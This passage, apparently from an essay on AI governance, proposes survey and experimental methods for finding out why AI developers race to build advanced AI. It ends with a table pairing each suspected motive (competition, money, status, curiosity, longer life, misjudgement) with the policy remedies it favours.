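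The main problem with such a survey is that staff may be embarrassed to admit that they hope to live for centuries. A list experiment would make it easier to answer truthfully. Researchers would show half the staff four possible reasons for working on AI and ask only how many apply to them. The other half would see the same four plus "I hope it will let me live much longer". Averages of 1.9 and 2.2 would imply that about 30% of the second group counted the extra reason, without anyone revealing an individual answer. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of about one reason, the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points. The experiment could distinguish a common motive from a rare one, but it couldn't show whether the motive made anyone hurry.

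A choice experiment could vary the motives separately. Each scenario would describe an AI system that its developers can launch now at a 10% risk of catastrophe or in five years at 5%. Researchers would change three features at random:

- a close rival exists, or there is none
- the developer gets public credit, or shares it anonymously with others
- life-extending treatments arrive in time for the participant, or only for the next generation

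These features give eight combinations, so the study could remove motives one at a time or in pairs. The third feature also helps separate fear of one's own death from a wish to save others. If people rushed just as much for treatments that would come too late for them, they would probably not be acting to save themselves.

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant a rival, so an obvious next step is to run it without one. Age didn't predict unsafe choices in their data, but the players were competing for small sums, not for more years of life. Hypothetical choices have the same weakness, since people may say they would wait five years but act differently when a competitor is about to launch. Most employees also don't choose launch dates.

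Surveys are of little use for studying the people who choose to race. With only 12 chief executives, a correlation between age and haste would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and a single unusual founder could create or erase that correlation. Researchers could instead compare private records written before a decision with the reasons given afterwards. The Musk trial made this possible for OpenAI. But lawyers choose which records become public, and executives who expect a lawsuit may stop writing candidly.

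Researchers could also measure whether companies test their next models for longer when a rival delays a model or falls behind. They would need the dates on which training and testing ended, which companies seldom publish. Because there are so few leading companies, a single incident or new law could affect all of them at once and hide the effect of a rival's delay.

A conditional agreement would test leaders' motives better than their statements do. Each company would promise to stop at a stated limit and admit inspectors, but the promise would take effect only once all its main rivals had signed too. A leader who is racing only because of competition should sign, because signing first would not put the company at a disadvantage. A refusal would suggest another motive, unless the leader distrusted the inspections, thought the limit was badly chosen or feared breaking competition law. The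 signatures would also show little if everyone expected one company to refuse.

### What each explanation would have people do

| Main driver | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|
| Competition | Joint limits with outside verification, and an exemption from competition law |
| Money | Liability for harm, and fewer spending commitments that depend on rapid growth |
| Status or power | Shared credit, more prestige for safety work, and control of AGI by several institutions |
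| Curiosity | Interesting problems that researchers can work on safely |
| Longer life | More research on ageing, including AI built only for medicine |
| Misjudgement | Public reports of dangerous incidents, and decisions by people outside the company |

Some remedies work against more than one driver of the race. Amodei's second essay on slowing down proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access and a limit on how fast AI improves itself, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Evaluators could reassure a company that its rivals were keeping an agreement, and could also notice a danger its own staff had grown used to.

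Other remedies could backfire if the diagnosis were wrong. Funding research on ageing would do some good whatever drives the race, but a government that relied on it to slow AI might wait decades for an effect. More prestige for safety work could give status-seeking founders a reason to take care, or it could just give them another title to compete for. An exemption from competition law would let frightened companies slow down together, but without outside verification it could also let companies motivated mainly by money limit competition and keep their prices high.
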